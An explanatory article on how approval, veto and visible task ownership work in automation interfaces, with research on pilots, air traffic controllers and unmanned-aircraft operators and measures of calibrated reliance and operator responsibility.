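# Approval, veto and visible task ownership in automation interfaces

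## How approval, veto and task ownership work

An automation interface is the set of screens, lights, sounds and controls through which a person, called the operator, supervises a machine that can act by itself. The operator is accountable for what the machine does, and designers use three mechanisms to keep the operator in charge. Under approval, the system proposes an action and does nothing until the operator agrees. Under veto, the system announces an action and carries it out unless the operator stops it. A display of task ownership shows whether the operator or the system is currently responsible for a given task. Airliner cockpits, missile batteries, air traffic control rooms and programming tools all use some version of these mechanisms. Each use raises the questions of whether the operator kept real power over the outcome and whether the operator accepted good proposals and stopped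 bad ones.

Suppose a driver is on a motorway when the navigation system finds a faster route that leaves at the next exit. Under approval, the screen shows the new route beside an "accept" button, and the system keeps the old route unless the driver presses the button. Under veto, the screen shows a ten-second countdown and a "cancel" button, and the system switches to the new route when the countdown ends unless the driver cancels. Those ten seconds are the veto window, the time between the system announcing an action and carrying it out. The exit is a commit point because once the car has taken it, pressing "cancel" does not bring the old route back.

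Now suppose the car can also steer itself. A wheel symbol on the dashboard is green while the car steers and grey while the driver steers, so the driver can see who owns the task. The driver can reclaim the task (take it back) by turning the wheel, and a chime sounds when this happens. The chime is transition feedback, a signal that a task's owner is about to change, is changing or has changed.

Approval and veto each apply to a single action, while ownership lasts as long as the task does. If the car has handed back the steering and the driver hasn't noticed, nobody is steering, and an "accept" button doesn't help because there is no proposal.

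### The ten levels of automation

The usual way to place approval and veto among other arrangements is the scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report that reviewed how people control remote submersibles and their mechanical arms. The right-hand column below follows from the definitions but is not part of the scale.

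| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Offers a shortlist | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
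| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it so decides | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | The action goes ahead |

Approval is level 5 on the scale and veto is level 6. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, match these levels to the human-factors terms "management by consent" and "management by exception", respectively. If the operator does nothing, the automation takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

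A level of automation describes a task, but people often misapply it to a whole machine. An unmanned aircraft has a guidance loop that keeps it flying, a navigation loop that takes it from point to point and a mission loop that determines the purpose of the flight. Cummings and Mitchell criticise earlier experiments for assigning one level to all three loops, which made it hard to tell which piece of automation had helped. Stages within one decision can also have different levels. The navigation system in the example gathers and analyses traffic data with no human involvement, and only the final choice of route is at level 5. The driver who presses "accept" has no other view of the traffic ahead and so has little to check the proposal against.

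### What silence means

Operators often don't respond, for many reasons. The driver may agree with the new route, may have missed the message while watching a lorry, or may still be thinking. In each case, the car stays on the old route under approval and switches to the new one under veto.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, make the same distinction for a weapon that classifies objects as targets. If the operator does nothing, the engagement halts when the human is "in the loop" and proceeds when the human is "on the loop".

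When the operator is absent or slow, approval can leave a good action undone, while veto can let the system carry out a bad one. The choice between them is therefore partly a choice about which mistake to risk. Neither default is safer in general. Missing a motorway exit delays a driver by a few minutes, but failing to intercept an incoming missile can kill people, and so can intercepting the wrong aircraft.

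An approval also leaves a record that somebody pressed a button, but when a veto goes unused, an investigator cannot tell from the missing press whether the operator judged the action sound or never saw the announcement.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers often ask people how much they trust automation. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the operator accepts, rejects or checks the machine's output.

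Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and circumstances limit whether the operator acts on that intention. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that a person may also have to rely on a system without trusting it much.

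People can rely on automation too much or too little. Overreliance is accepting wrong output or failing to stop a wrong action. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Underreliance is rejecting or redoing output that is right, as when operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Calibrated reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

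Automation bias is one explanation of overreliance, and authors define it differently. Cummings and Mitchell say it occurs when operators do not look for evidence against a computer's recommendation. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes people who defer to the system even when contrary evidence is available. The difference matters to designers because showing the contrary evidence more clearly might help an operator who has not looked for it but do little for one who has seen it and deferred anyway. Overreliance can also occur without bias. An operator with two seconds to answer may accept a wrong proposal only because they lack time.

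A trust questionnaire cannot show whether reliance is calibrated, however well it is worded. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, argues that survey scales suit attitudes such as trust but may be inadequate for behaviours such as reliance. Trust is also harder to score than it looks. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) tested the most commonly used trust questionnaire on 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rated them. The questionnaire's designers had proposed a single scale from distrust to trust, but the answers fitted two factors better, one for trust and one for distrust.

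Even a questionnaire that measured trust perfectly would not show whether operators can catch a machine's errors. Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time and its operator believes that. The operator's trust matches the machine's capability, which is what Lee and See mean by calibrated trust. But the operator might still approve every proposal unread and catch no errors. Calibrated reliance requires telling correct proposals from incorrect ones, and an accurate opinion of the machine's overall reliability does not give the operator that ability. The same caution applies to stated preferences, such as pilots' preference for approval over veto.

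### Two acceptance rates

Measuring calibrated reliance requires both the share of correct proposals that the operator accepts, which should be high, and the share of incorrect ones, which should be low. Under veto, the operator accepts a proposal by not stopping it.

Organisations more often report a single overall approval rate, including for AI agents. Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong. One reviewer approves 98% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. A second reviewer reads nothing and approves proposals at random at the same overall rate, 96.1%.

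| | Right proposals accepted (of 950) | Wrong proposals accepted (of 50) | Total approved | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who reads | 931 | 30 | 961 | 20 |
| Reviewer who approves at random | about 913 | about 48 | about 961 | about 2 |

The approval rate is the same for both, yet the reviewer who reads catches ten times as many errors. Nobody can infer scrutiny from the approval rate, because it mixes the two shares in proportion to how often each kind of proposal occurs:

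$$\text{approval rate} = 0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.961$$

Many other pairs of shares give the same total. With 961 approvals, the 39 rejections could all be errors or all be sound proposals, so an approval rate of 96.1% is compatible with catching anything from none to 39 of the 50 errors. A perfect reviewer would approve 95% of proposals, only five percentage points below the rate of someone who approved everything without checking.

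Even the reviewer who reads the proposals misses three in five errors, and 19 of the 39 rejections were of correct proposals. Whether that is good enough depends on how much effort it takes to redo correct work that was rejected and what effects a wrong action has, neither of which these figures measure.

The approval rate may be popular because anyone can read it off a log. Calculating the two shares requires knowing which proposals were wrong. Experimenters know this because they plant the errors, but in daily operation someone has to audit the decisions afterwards. The rarer the errors, the less certain the result. With 50 wrong proposals, an observed catch rate of 40% has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points.

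### Formal and effective authority

A driver with a "cancel" button has formal authority over the route, meaning the right and the technical ability to stop or change the action. Effective authority is how much the driver's involvement changes what happens. If the countdown gives the driver only half a second to cancel, the driver has formal authority but almost no effective authority.

Douer and Meyer draw a similar distinction between role responsibility, the duties for which an operator is accountable, and causal responsibility, the operator's actual influence on outcomes. They give several reasons why the two can differ. An organisation may assign a duty but withhold the power to perform it, which is known as a responsibility-authority double bind. The operator may have the power but find the system too opaque to use it. Or the operator may be free to override anything but still make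 little difference to how often each outcome occurs, because of how the machine and the environment behave. In all these cases the operator may bear the full legal blame. Writers whom Douer and Meyer draw on call such a person a "moral crumple zone".

The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had complete formal authority in November 2010, when an engine of their Airbus A380 broke apart after take-off from Singapore. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, describe how the pilots worked through alerts for more than 90 minutes. The monitoring system often prompted them to repeat the same actions, even as a fuel leak pushed the aircraft further out of balance. No rule required the pilots to let the list of alerts set their priorities, but they did so for a long time. Eventually they put the remaining items aside, asked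 what on the aircraft still worked, and planned the landing from there. They had the same formal authority throughout, but their own judgement shaped the flight more once they stopped following the list.

### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification model, ResQu for short, attaches a number to something close to effective authority. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of zero. For an outcome $Z$ whose possible values $z$ have probabilities $p(z)$, the entropy is

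$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

In Douer and Meyer's example $Z$ is whether a weapon engages an object, and $Y$ is the machine's verdict on whether the object is a target. The operator's share is

$$\mathrm{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

The denominator is an outsider's uncertainty about the outcome before learning anything, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains after the outsider learns the machine's verdict. The model has no other source of noise, so the remaining uncertainty must come from the operator. The share is 0 if the verdict always determines the outcome and 1 if the verdict doesn't help predict it.

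If a machine recommends acting in half of all cases, an operator who always follows it has a share of 0. The share rises to about 0.08 if the operator departs from the recommendations in 1% of cases, evenly in both directions, and to about 0.47 if the operator does so in 10%.

The formula doesn't measure whether the operator was right to depart from the recommendations. An operator who overrides one recommendation in ten at random gets 0.47, as does one who overrides exactly the tenth that the machine got wrong, if the errors fall evenly in both directions. A high share therefore shows that the operator had influence, but the two acceptance rates are still needed to tell whether that influence did any good.

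To see what share a *good* operator would have, Douer and Meyer calculated it for an ideal one, who is perfectly rational and knows exactly how capable the machine is. These are results of theory, with no human subjects. They describe the skill of each party by its sensitivity, $d'$, which measures how far apart targets and non-targets look to that party, in standard deviations. (The reviewer who reads, in the example of 1,000 proposals, has a sensitivity of about 1.8 in telling right proposals from wrong ones; the one who approves at random has 0.)

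The operator's share falls below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and it is close to zero when the machine's sensitivity is more than triple. The share is 40% to 60% when the two are equally good. When they are equally poor, it is 60% to 80%, because the operator has little reason to defer to a poor machine.

Adding a human therefore does not guarantee human control. An operator who makes the best possible use of a much better machine has almost no influence for that very reason. A low share thus doesn't prove that the operator is lazy, and ordering the operator to stay in the loop does not raise it. Douer and Meyer call such simple demands potentially "misleading and futile". On their analysis, the operator's share is significant only where the operator contributes something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information. A difference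 in values also raises it. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% once their thresholds for acting differ more than tenfold.

The model also assumes that behaviour is stable over time. Approval fatigue breaks that assumption, because people scrutinise requests less as they answer many similar ones. An analyst who suspects fatigue would have to recalculate the share periodically.

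Its most surprising result is that the choice between approval and veto makes no difference to the score. In both cases, the operator gets the same information and makes the same decision, and only the need to press a button differs. This holds for an ideal operator with unlimited time, whose silence is always deliberate. Real operators miss announcements or are still deciding when the veto window closes. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model ignores time, and they list decision time among the things a later version should include.

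## Pilots and controllers asked to approve a machine's proposal

Airline pilots strongly prefer approval to veto. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 of them about three ways of managing cockpit automation: approval, veto, and full automation. Pilots who chose approval most often gave control as their reason.

Pilots generally preferred approval but leaned towards veto when time was short, when workload was high and when the task was not critical. This makes sense because each approval takes attention, and a pilot descending towards a busy airport has little to spare. But a veto protects pilots only if they notice a bad action before it happens, and busy pilots are less likely to notice.

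The same survey suggests that many pilots lacked the control they wanted. Automation had surprised 78.2% of the pilots surveyed, and many said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both. Both complaints can apply to the same cockpit because a pilot can override the automation either by taking the controls or by giving the computer new instructions. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, cites a study in which more than 75% of the override problems that pilots reported involved reprogramming the automation, while far fewer involved taking manual control.

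Approval gives pilots control only if they can tell what they are approving. Olson and Sarter tested this in a flight simulator.

### Clearances with planted errors

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft by issuing clearances, instructions such as "descend to 10,000 feet". A data link sends clearances to the cockpit as digital messages instead of speech. The aircraft's flight management computer stores the route and steers along it through the autopilot. With a data link, the computer can load a clearance directly, so the pilot doesn't have to type it in.

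In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to a series of clearances. Each descent contained a different planted conflict that a pilot who understood the proposal would have had reason to stop. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines the two broad kinds of conflict used. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is at fault, while in an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect or want.

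| Conflict | What clashes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance and other flight constraints or regulations | A clearance to fly faster than the speed limit at that height |
| Impossible goal | The clearance and the aircraft's current state | A clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft |
| Implementation: too little | The pilot's expectation and an omission by the automation | The computer loads a new altitude but not the speed that came with it |
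| Implementation: too much | The pilot's expectation and an extra action by the automation | The computer changes the runway and also deletes altitude limits |
| Implementation: wrong manner | The pilot's expectation and the automation's method | The computer descends late and steeply when the pilot wanted an early, gentle descent |

The "descend" example is Olson and Sarter's own, and the runway example describes how some real flight computers behave. The other three are illustrations.

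Besides the type of conflict, the researchers varied the time pressure on the pilots, whether the data link display used text or graphics, and how the clearance reached the flight computer.

Pilots often missed the conflicts and so let the machine take actions they should have stopped. They did worse under time pressure. They were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, especially those in which the automation did more than they expected. This is overreliance as defined here. The pilots had full formal authority because they could refuse any action, but they had little effective authority over a fault they had not seen.

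According to Olson, pilots whose clearances loaded automatically into the computer knew less about the current state of their own aircraft than pilots who typed them in, and were less likely to catch the "descent" to a higher altitude. Typing in an altitude makes a pilot look at the number, which is a chance to compare it with the altimeter. Without that check, some pilots also intervened late or in the wrong way when the aircraft unexpectedly climbed. For example, some troubleshot an autopilot they presumed to be faulty, although it was following the clearance they had accepted.

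### Why the pilots missed what the computer did

A pilot can catch an impossible goal by comparing the altitude in the clearance with the aircraft's current altitude, both of which are available before the pilot approves. An implementation conflict is harder to catch because it lies in the computer's future behaviour. Before consenting, the pilot must predict what the computer will do with the clearance and compare that with what the flight requires. The pilot can't detect the conflict from the clearance alone, because the clearance itself may be sensible.

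Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to a combination of pilots' difficulty predicting the system's behaviour and the system's poor feedback. These problems reinforce each other because of how pilots monitor an automated cockpit. Earlier pilots regularly scanned all the instruments, but Olson describes how pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This works reasonably well when the automation does too little, since the pilot looks for an expected change and finds it missing. When the automation does too much, the pilot finds every expected change and has no reason to look where the extra action shows up.

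Some flight computers delete all the altitude limits on the approach whenever the pilot selects a different landing runway. Designers chose this rule because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which requires a new descent. But when the change is only a sidestep to a parallel runway, air traffic control expects the aircraft to keep to the old limits. Pilots often see the new runway on the display, consider the job done and don't notice the deletion, and the aircraft then misses an altitude that the controller assigned.

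The computer cannot find out which kind of runway change the pilot intends, so the designers had to guess in advance, and the pilot cannot see their guess in the cockpit. Automated systems often show what they are doing but give little information about why. A pilot who could see the reason for the deletion ("new runway, so new descent") could probably see that it did not apply.

Pilots can miss information even when it is available in the cockpit. A flight computer holds far more data than its small screen can show at once, so pilots have to know that they need an item and remember which page it is on. In one simulator experiment that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed to detect an error still missed it. The page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

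The crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 involved the same gap between a goal and its execution, though here the crew gave the instruction. They had accepted an unexpected clearance for a straight-in approach and were short of time. They meant to fly to a navigation point called Rozo, but the "R" they entered into the flight computer was the code for a different beacon, near Bogotá, roughly 100 miles away in the opposite direction. The computer turned the aircraft almost completely around while it was descending among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to realise that they were heading the wrong way, and the aircraft hit high ground. A human navigator told to turn away from the destination would probably have asked the captain to confirm the instruction.

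Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, lists high trust in air traffic control among the factors that contributed to poor detection, along with time pressure and the type of conflict. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. But low trust in the automation also contributed to poor detection, even though distrust might be expected to make people check more carefully. One possible reason is that pilots who distrust automation use it less and so are worse at predicting it, but this is a guess. Whatever the reason, designers cannot rely on distrustful operators to catch errors. Olson does not list the choice between text and graphics as a contributor.

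Some proposals are also too complex for anyone to check in the time available. Olson describes a study in which pilots often followed risky suggestions from a flight-planning aid that left the projected track of hazardous weather out of its calculations. He considers this a way for automation to take over the pilot's authority, even though the pilot makes the final choice, because the machine's reasoning is too complex for the pilot to assess.

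### Controllers offered their own solutions

Operators can also refuse proposals that are right. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst studied this among air traffic controllers in MUFASA, a project within SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management. Controllers had rejected automated advice in earlier attempts to introduce it. One suspected cause was that the software solved problems differently from the controllers. For example, an algorithm might always choose the shortest route, when a controller would prefer a longer one that makes two aircraft diverge.

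The researchers used the term "strategic conformance" for the match between the machine's way of solving a problem and the operator's own. Testing its effect seemed to require software that could solve problems the way each individual controller did, which nobody had. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes how the team instead had people supply the solutions and presented them as a machine's output.

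Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part, most of them working en-route traffic, with an average of two and a half years' experience. In the first week they handled simulated traffic by hand. Each two-minute scenario contained one designed conflict, in which two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other, and the team recorded how each controller solved it. Two weeks later the same controllers handled the same traffic again, this time with an "automation advisory" that proposed a change of heading, speed or both. Half the advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution. The other half replayed a colleague's, which also worked but differed in the choice of aircraft, the type of change or its direction.

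The researchers rotated the map to a different angle each time and renamed the entry and exit points so that the controllers would not recognise the replays. In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised their own solutions.

Each advisory came with a beep, a box with "accept" and "reject" buttons, and a 15-second limit. In some runs an unanswered advisory lapsed (approval), and in others it took effect (veto). The results below combine both kinds of run.

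| | Controller's own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Agreement rating (standardised, average 0) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

Conformance had a statistically significant effect on controllers' acceptance of solutions, their stated agreement with them and their overall response time. Controllers accepted their own solutions about a third more often than a colleague's and took a second less to respond.

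The controllers also rejected 64 of the 256 proposals (25%) that were their own solutions from two weeks earlier. The project page for TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, the follow-up, gives 61 (23.8%), but 64 agrees with the 337 acceptances Westin reports overall.

Every rejection in the experiment counts as underreliance because every advisory was workable, but a controller who rejected one may have been following instructions. The researchers had told the controllers that an advisory would always solve the traffic conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and had encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. Rejecting an advisory in the simulator also meant losing only a few seconds.

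Because no advisory was wrong, the experiment measured only how often controllers accept correct proposals, and a controller who accepted every one without reading it would have had a perfect record. It could not test whether controllers reject wrong proposals, which calibrated reliance also requires.

Controllers accepted more advisories when traffic was heavy. They accepted 74.6% in the complex scenarios, which had roughly 8 to 14 aircraft in the sector, and 57.0% in the simple ones, which had about 3 to 8. This effect is nearly as large as that of conformance. It could mean that busy controllers make better use of help. Westin suggests instead that under time pressure they stopped evaluating the advisories fully. Several controllers said in interviews that when workload was high they felt "driven" by the interface and cut short their own assessment of the traffic. If Westin is right, they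 would also have accepted bad advisories more readily, and the heavy-traffic result would be an early form of the failure that Olson and Sarter saw in pilots. Only an experiment with planted errors could tell the two explanations apart.

Approval and veto produced no detectable difference, so the team combined them. Controllers typically answered within five or six seconds and seldom let the 15 seconds run out, so it hardly mattered what would have happened if they hadn't answered. With ample time and one advisory at a time, they came close to the ideal operator in Douer and Meyer's model.

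### Why controllers turned down their own solutions

If controllers reject even their own solutions when they believe a machine produced them, they may be prejudiced against machines. They may also dislike advice from anybody, or solve the same problem differently from one time to the next. Or the replay may not have captured what mattered to the controller about the original solution.

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn gave 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, the same right-angle traffic conflict four times without advice. Most controllers were consistent when the researchers described their solutions by strategy. Seven always steered their chosen aircraft behind the other one, four always steered it in front, and three did each twice. They were much less consistent when the solutions were described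 by specific commands, and only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. In his thesis, Westin also concludes from data across the studies that controllers are consistent about the broad plan but not about details such as whether to turn left or right, or by how much.

An advisory, however, specifies which aircraft to turn, how far and in which direction. A controller who always sends one aircraft behind the other might turn one of them on Monday and the other on Friday, and on Friday would find Monday's solution unfamiliar. The researchers consider this variability a plausible cause of the 25%. It also fits the response times. Westin had expected controllers to reject a colleague's solution quickly, because the mismatch should be obvious, but they rejected their own faster. He suspects that some replays no longer matched the controller's style at all, perhaps because the controller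 had since learned a better solution and remembered the old one as poor.

The replays may also not all have been exact. The thesis describes them as exact copies of earlier solutions, but the follow-up paper says the first experiment mixed exact copies with averages of what a controller had done over several repetitions. An averaged solution might be one the controller never chose.

To test for prejudice, Westin and colleagues gave advisories to five experienced controllers, telling them in one session that the advisories came from a human controller and in another that they came from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories. With so few refusals, the experiment could not show whether the supposed source affected acceptance. In a questionnaire, the controllers rated the "human" solutions as somewhat safer and more like their own, though the solutions were identical.

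The near-total acceptance may not reflect real agreement, although agreement ratings were generally high. Two respondents agreed that they had accepted advisories despite disagreeing with them, and one explained that he or she "had no reason to distrust them". The researchers describe this behaviour as an "accept all" strategy. As with the heavy traffic in the first experiment, all the advisories were workable, so accepting every one never caused a problem.

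The follow-up also weakens the case for strategic conformance. The nine trainees accepted 77.8% of their own solutions and 66.7% of their colleagues'. This difference was in the same direction as before but, as *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* also reports, it was not statistically significant. The experienced controllers' acceptance rates left no room for a difference. The follow-up could easily have missed a real effect with groups this small, but the clear evidence for conformance still comes from the one experiment at Shannon.

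Even if the effect is real, it raises acceptance without improving judgement. Westin warns that operators can come to trust a system built to resemble them regardless of how well it performs, and his team concedes that such a system will sometimes reproduce human errors. A controller with a mistaken habit would find it especially easy to accept a proposal that repeated the mistake. The researchers suggest using conformance mainly when a system is new. The software would first propose what each controller would have done, then gradually move towards better solutions once controllers were used to it. This plan depends on controllers still checking the proposals when they become unfamiliar.

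### What an approval request has to contain

Consent is informed when the operator knows what will happen after pressing the button. Olson and Sarter's results suggest that naming the goal is not enough, because the errors pilots missed most often were in the execution. A request should therefore state what the machine will change, especially any change the operator did not ask for. In the runway case, "Change to the parallel runway?" states only the goal. A better request would also list the two altitude limits that the change deletes. The pilot would then not have to predict the deletion or look for it afterwards. Users face the same problem when software requests permission to run a command without showing what the command will alter.

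The request also needs to include the reason for any such change. Designers build assumptions into the automation, and operators can correct a wrong assumption only if they can see it. A message such as "Deleting altitude limits because the landing direction may have changed" lets a pilot who is moving to a parallel runway spot the mistake at once.

For goal conflicts, the most useful addition to the request is the aircraft's current state beside the proposed one. With "Descend to 12,000 feet (now at 11,000)", even a pilot who has lost track of the altitude, as pilots with automatic loading tended to, can see that the clearance is impossible. The request might also show where the goal came from. Olson points out that a pilot is less likely to know about goals that come from designers or, over a data link, from people and machines on the ground. But high trust in air traffic control was associated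 with poorer detection, so a label showing that the controller sent a clearance might make pilots check it less.

Operators also need grounds for accepting a good proposal that differs from the one they would have chosen. The trainees in the Swedish study used two versions of a display that marked which headings and speeds were safe. They reported that the richer version made the reasoning behind a solution much easier to understand, yet they accepted no more advisories with it. One possible reason, according to Westin and colleagues, is that the display showed the traffic constraints but not why the machine had picked one safe solution over another. A controller who prefers a different solution needs to know why the machine's might be better, for instance because it delays one aircraft by less or avoids a second traffic conflict further on.

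The operator must also know what will happen if they don't respond. In the Shannon experiment, the approval and veto versions of the advisory looked alike until the 15 seconds ran out. This did little harm because controllers nearly always answered. In daily work, an operator who mistook a veto advisory for an approval one could let an action through while believing it was still waiting for approval.

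Operators have limited time to take all of this in. The controllers spent about five seconds on each advisory, and slightly less when traffic was heavy. The pilots with the cluttered page show that people can look straight at the relevant number and miss it. A request that lists every consequence in the same type could therefore be as uninformative as one that lists none. Side effects are the best candidates for the first line, because a pilot who checks only for the expected changes will otherwise miss them.

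## Supervision by veto: unmanned aircraft and air traffic control

The controllers at Shannon dealt with one advisory at a time and had 15 seconds for each, so it made little difference whether silence counted as approval or rejection. An operator who supervises several machines can miss the entire veto window on one while busy with another.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan tested a veto design under that kind of load in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (2005). They built a simulator called MAUVE (Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment), in which one person supervised four unmanned aircraft on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. Cummings and Mitchell describe the same experiment in a shorter paper.

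### Four aircraft and a 30-second veto window

The simulated aircraft flew themselves along planned routes. At each target, an aircraft had a ten-second period for arming its weapon, followed by 20 seconds for firing. The operator had to keep all four aircraft on schedule, steer them around threats and change the plan when new orders arrived in a chat window. The most urgent orders appeared in red with a sound. Some of these removed a target from the mission, after which firing at it was an error.

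Twelve people took part, nine of them officer trainees or serving officers. None had serious experience with unmanned aircraft, and each received 90 to 120 minutes of training. The researchers randomly assigned three people to each of four versions of the decision support. They called the versions manual, passive, active and super active, but this section uses descriptive names for the groups.

| Group | Level of automation | What the computer provided | Who armed and fired |
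|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1 | Deadlines and arrival times in a text table | The operator |
| Timeline | 2 | The same information as coloured timelines | The operator |
| Advice | 4 | Timelines, warnings of busy periods and suggested delays | The operator |
| Veto | 6 | Timelines and automatic arming and firing | The computer, unless the operator stopped it |

In the veto group, a box appeared beside an aircraft's timeline up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing. It showed the target, the action and a countdown, and it was yellow for arming and red for firing. The operator could cancel the action from the box. The operator could also cancel it by removing the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps but didn't require waiting for the box to appear.

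Every participant completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. The simulation ran at about four times real speed, so the 30-second window does not show how long the window should be in a real mission.

MAUVE had no approval group (level 5) because the researchers considered approval similar to veto (level 6). The screens might well look alike, but if the operator does nothing, a strike is not carried out at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

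### Why the veto group scored well

Workload had a clearer effect than the type of decision support. With 13 events instead of seven, participants scored lower, left aircraft waiting longer and destroyed more wrong targets. The four groups' scores did not differ significantly in the seven-event session. In the 13-event session, the veto group scored significantly higher than the advice group, but not significantly higher than the text or timeline groups.

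The table gives the best and worst groups on five measures. Each p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the factor had no effect. The researchers treated values below 0.05 as significant. Waiting time is the time an aircraft spent without something it needed from the operator.

| Measure | Best | Worst | p-value for decision support | p-value for workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
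| Performance score | Veto | Advice | 0.076 | 0.001 |
| Total waiting time | Veto | Advice | 0.018 | below 0.001 |
| Situation awareness | Veto | Advice | 0.112 | 0.002 |
| Spare attention | Timeline | Text | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Wrong targets destroyed | Timeline and advice | Text and veto | 0.878 | 0.034 |

Part of the veto group's lead comes from how the researchers built the measures. The performance score rewarded hitting targets on time, and the computer never forgot to fire. The situation awareness score, which should reflect how well operators understood what was going on, partly counted how long aircraft loitered at targets because the operator hadn't noticed them. Automatic firing prevents much of that loitering, so a veto operator could get a better awareness score without being any more aware. (Cummings and Mitchell attribute the awareness scores to questions asked in the chat window.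 Mitchell and colleagues explain that they dropped those answers as inconsistent and used observers' ratings instead.)

The scoring also deducted 45 points for destroying a wrong target, the same number it awarded for a correct hit of average value. A commander who thinks a wrong strike is far worse than a missed target might rank the groups differently.

Automatic firing also freed less of the operators' attention than the researchers expected. They measured spare attention by how quickly participants answered questions in the chat window, and over the two sessions the veto group was no faster than the text group. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that veto operators had to work harder to keep track of events because they were no longer carrying out the strikes themselves.

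The advice group did worst because it acted on too many warnings. The computer highlighted future periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and suggested delaying a target's deadline. Operators then tried to fix the whole schedule instead of focusing on the next few minutes. In the harder session they averaged 27 requests for delays, almost one a minute, and neglected the aircraft that needed immediate attention. Warnings about the next five minutes were much more reliable than those about events 10 to 15 minutes away, but under stress operators treated all the predicted events as equally likely.

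### Eight wrong strikes

Mitchell and colleagues report in their summary that the veto condition performed best on several measures but had more catastrophic events, in which an aircraft destroyed a "friendly" target. They actually counted strikes on targets that new orders had removed from the mission, a measure they chose with accidents such as the Patriot missile shootdowns of friendly aircraft in mind.

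There were eight such strikes in the whole experiment, one in the easier sessions and seven in the harder ones. The text group, whose operators fired every weapon themselves, had the most. The veto group came next, and the timeline and advice groups tied for the fewest. Given this ranking and the total of eight, the veto group can have destroyed at most three more wrong targets than either of those two groups.

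A difference that small may well be chance. Each participant had nominally five opportunities to destroy a removed target, so a group of three had 15, and a single strike moves a group's error rate by about seven percentage points. One unusually careless person could account for a group's rank, and at least one session contained two of the eight strikes. By a standard sample-size calculation, an experiment needs about 200 opportunities per group for an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 10% from one of 20%. At five opportunities each, that means 40 participants per group, even if each person's errors are independent.

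These data therefore contain almost no information about whether veto is as safe as the alternatives, and the p-value of 0.878 is not evidence that it is. The effect of workload is better supported because every participant completed both sessions and so served as their own comparison.

The total also combines two kinds of failure. Operators in the text group failed by pressing one button to arm the weapon and another to fire it, while those in the veto group failed by doing nothing. Mitchell and colleagues count both as errors of commission, meaning wrong actions, though in the veto group the computer acted. Text operators made mistakes even though firing required two button presses. The researchers suggest that these operators had fallen into an automatic routine of scanning and firing, or had too little time between the cancellation and the deadline.

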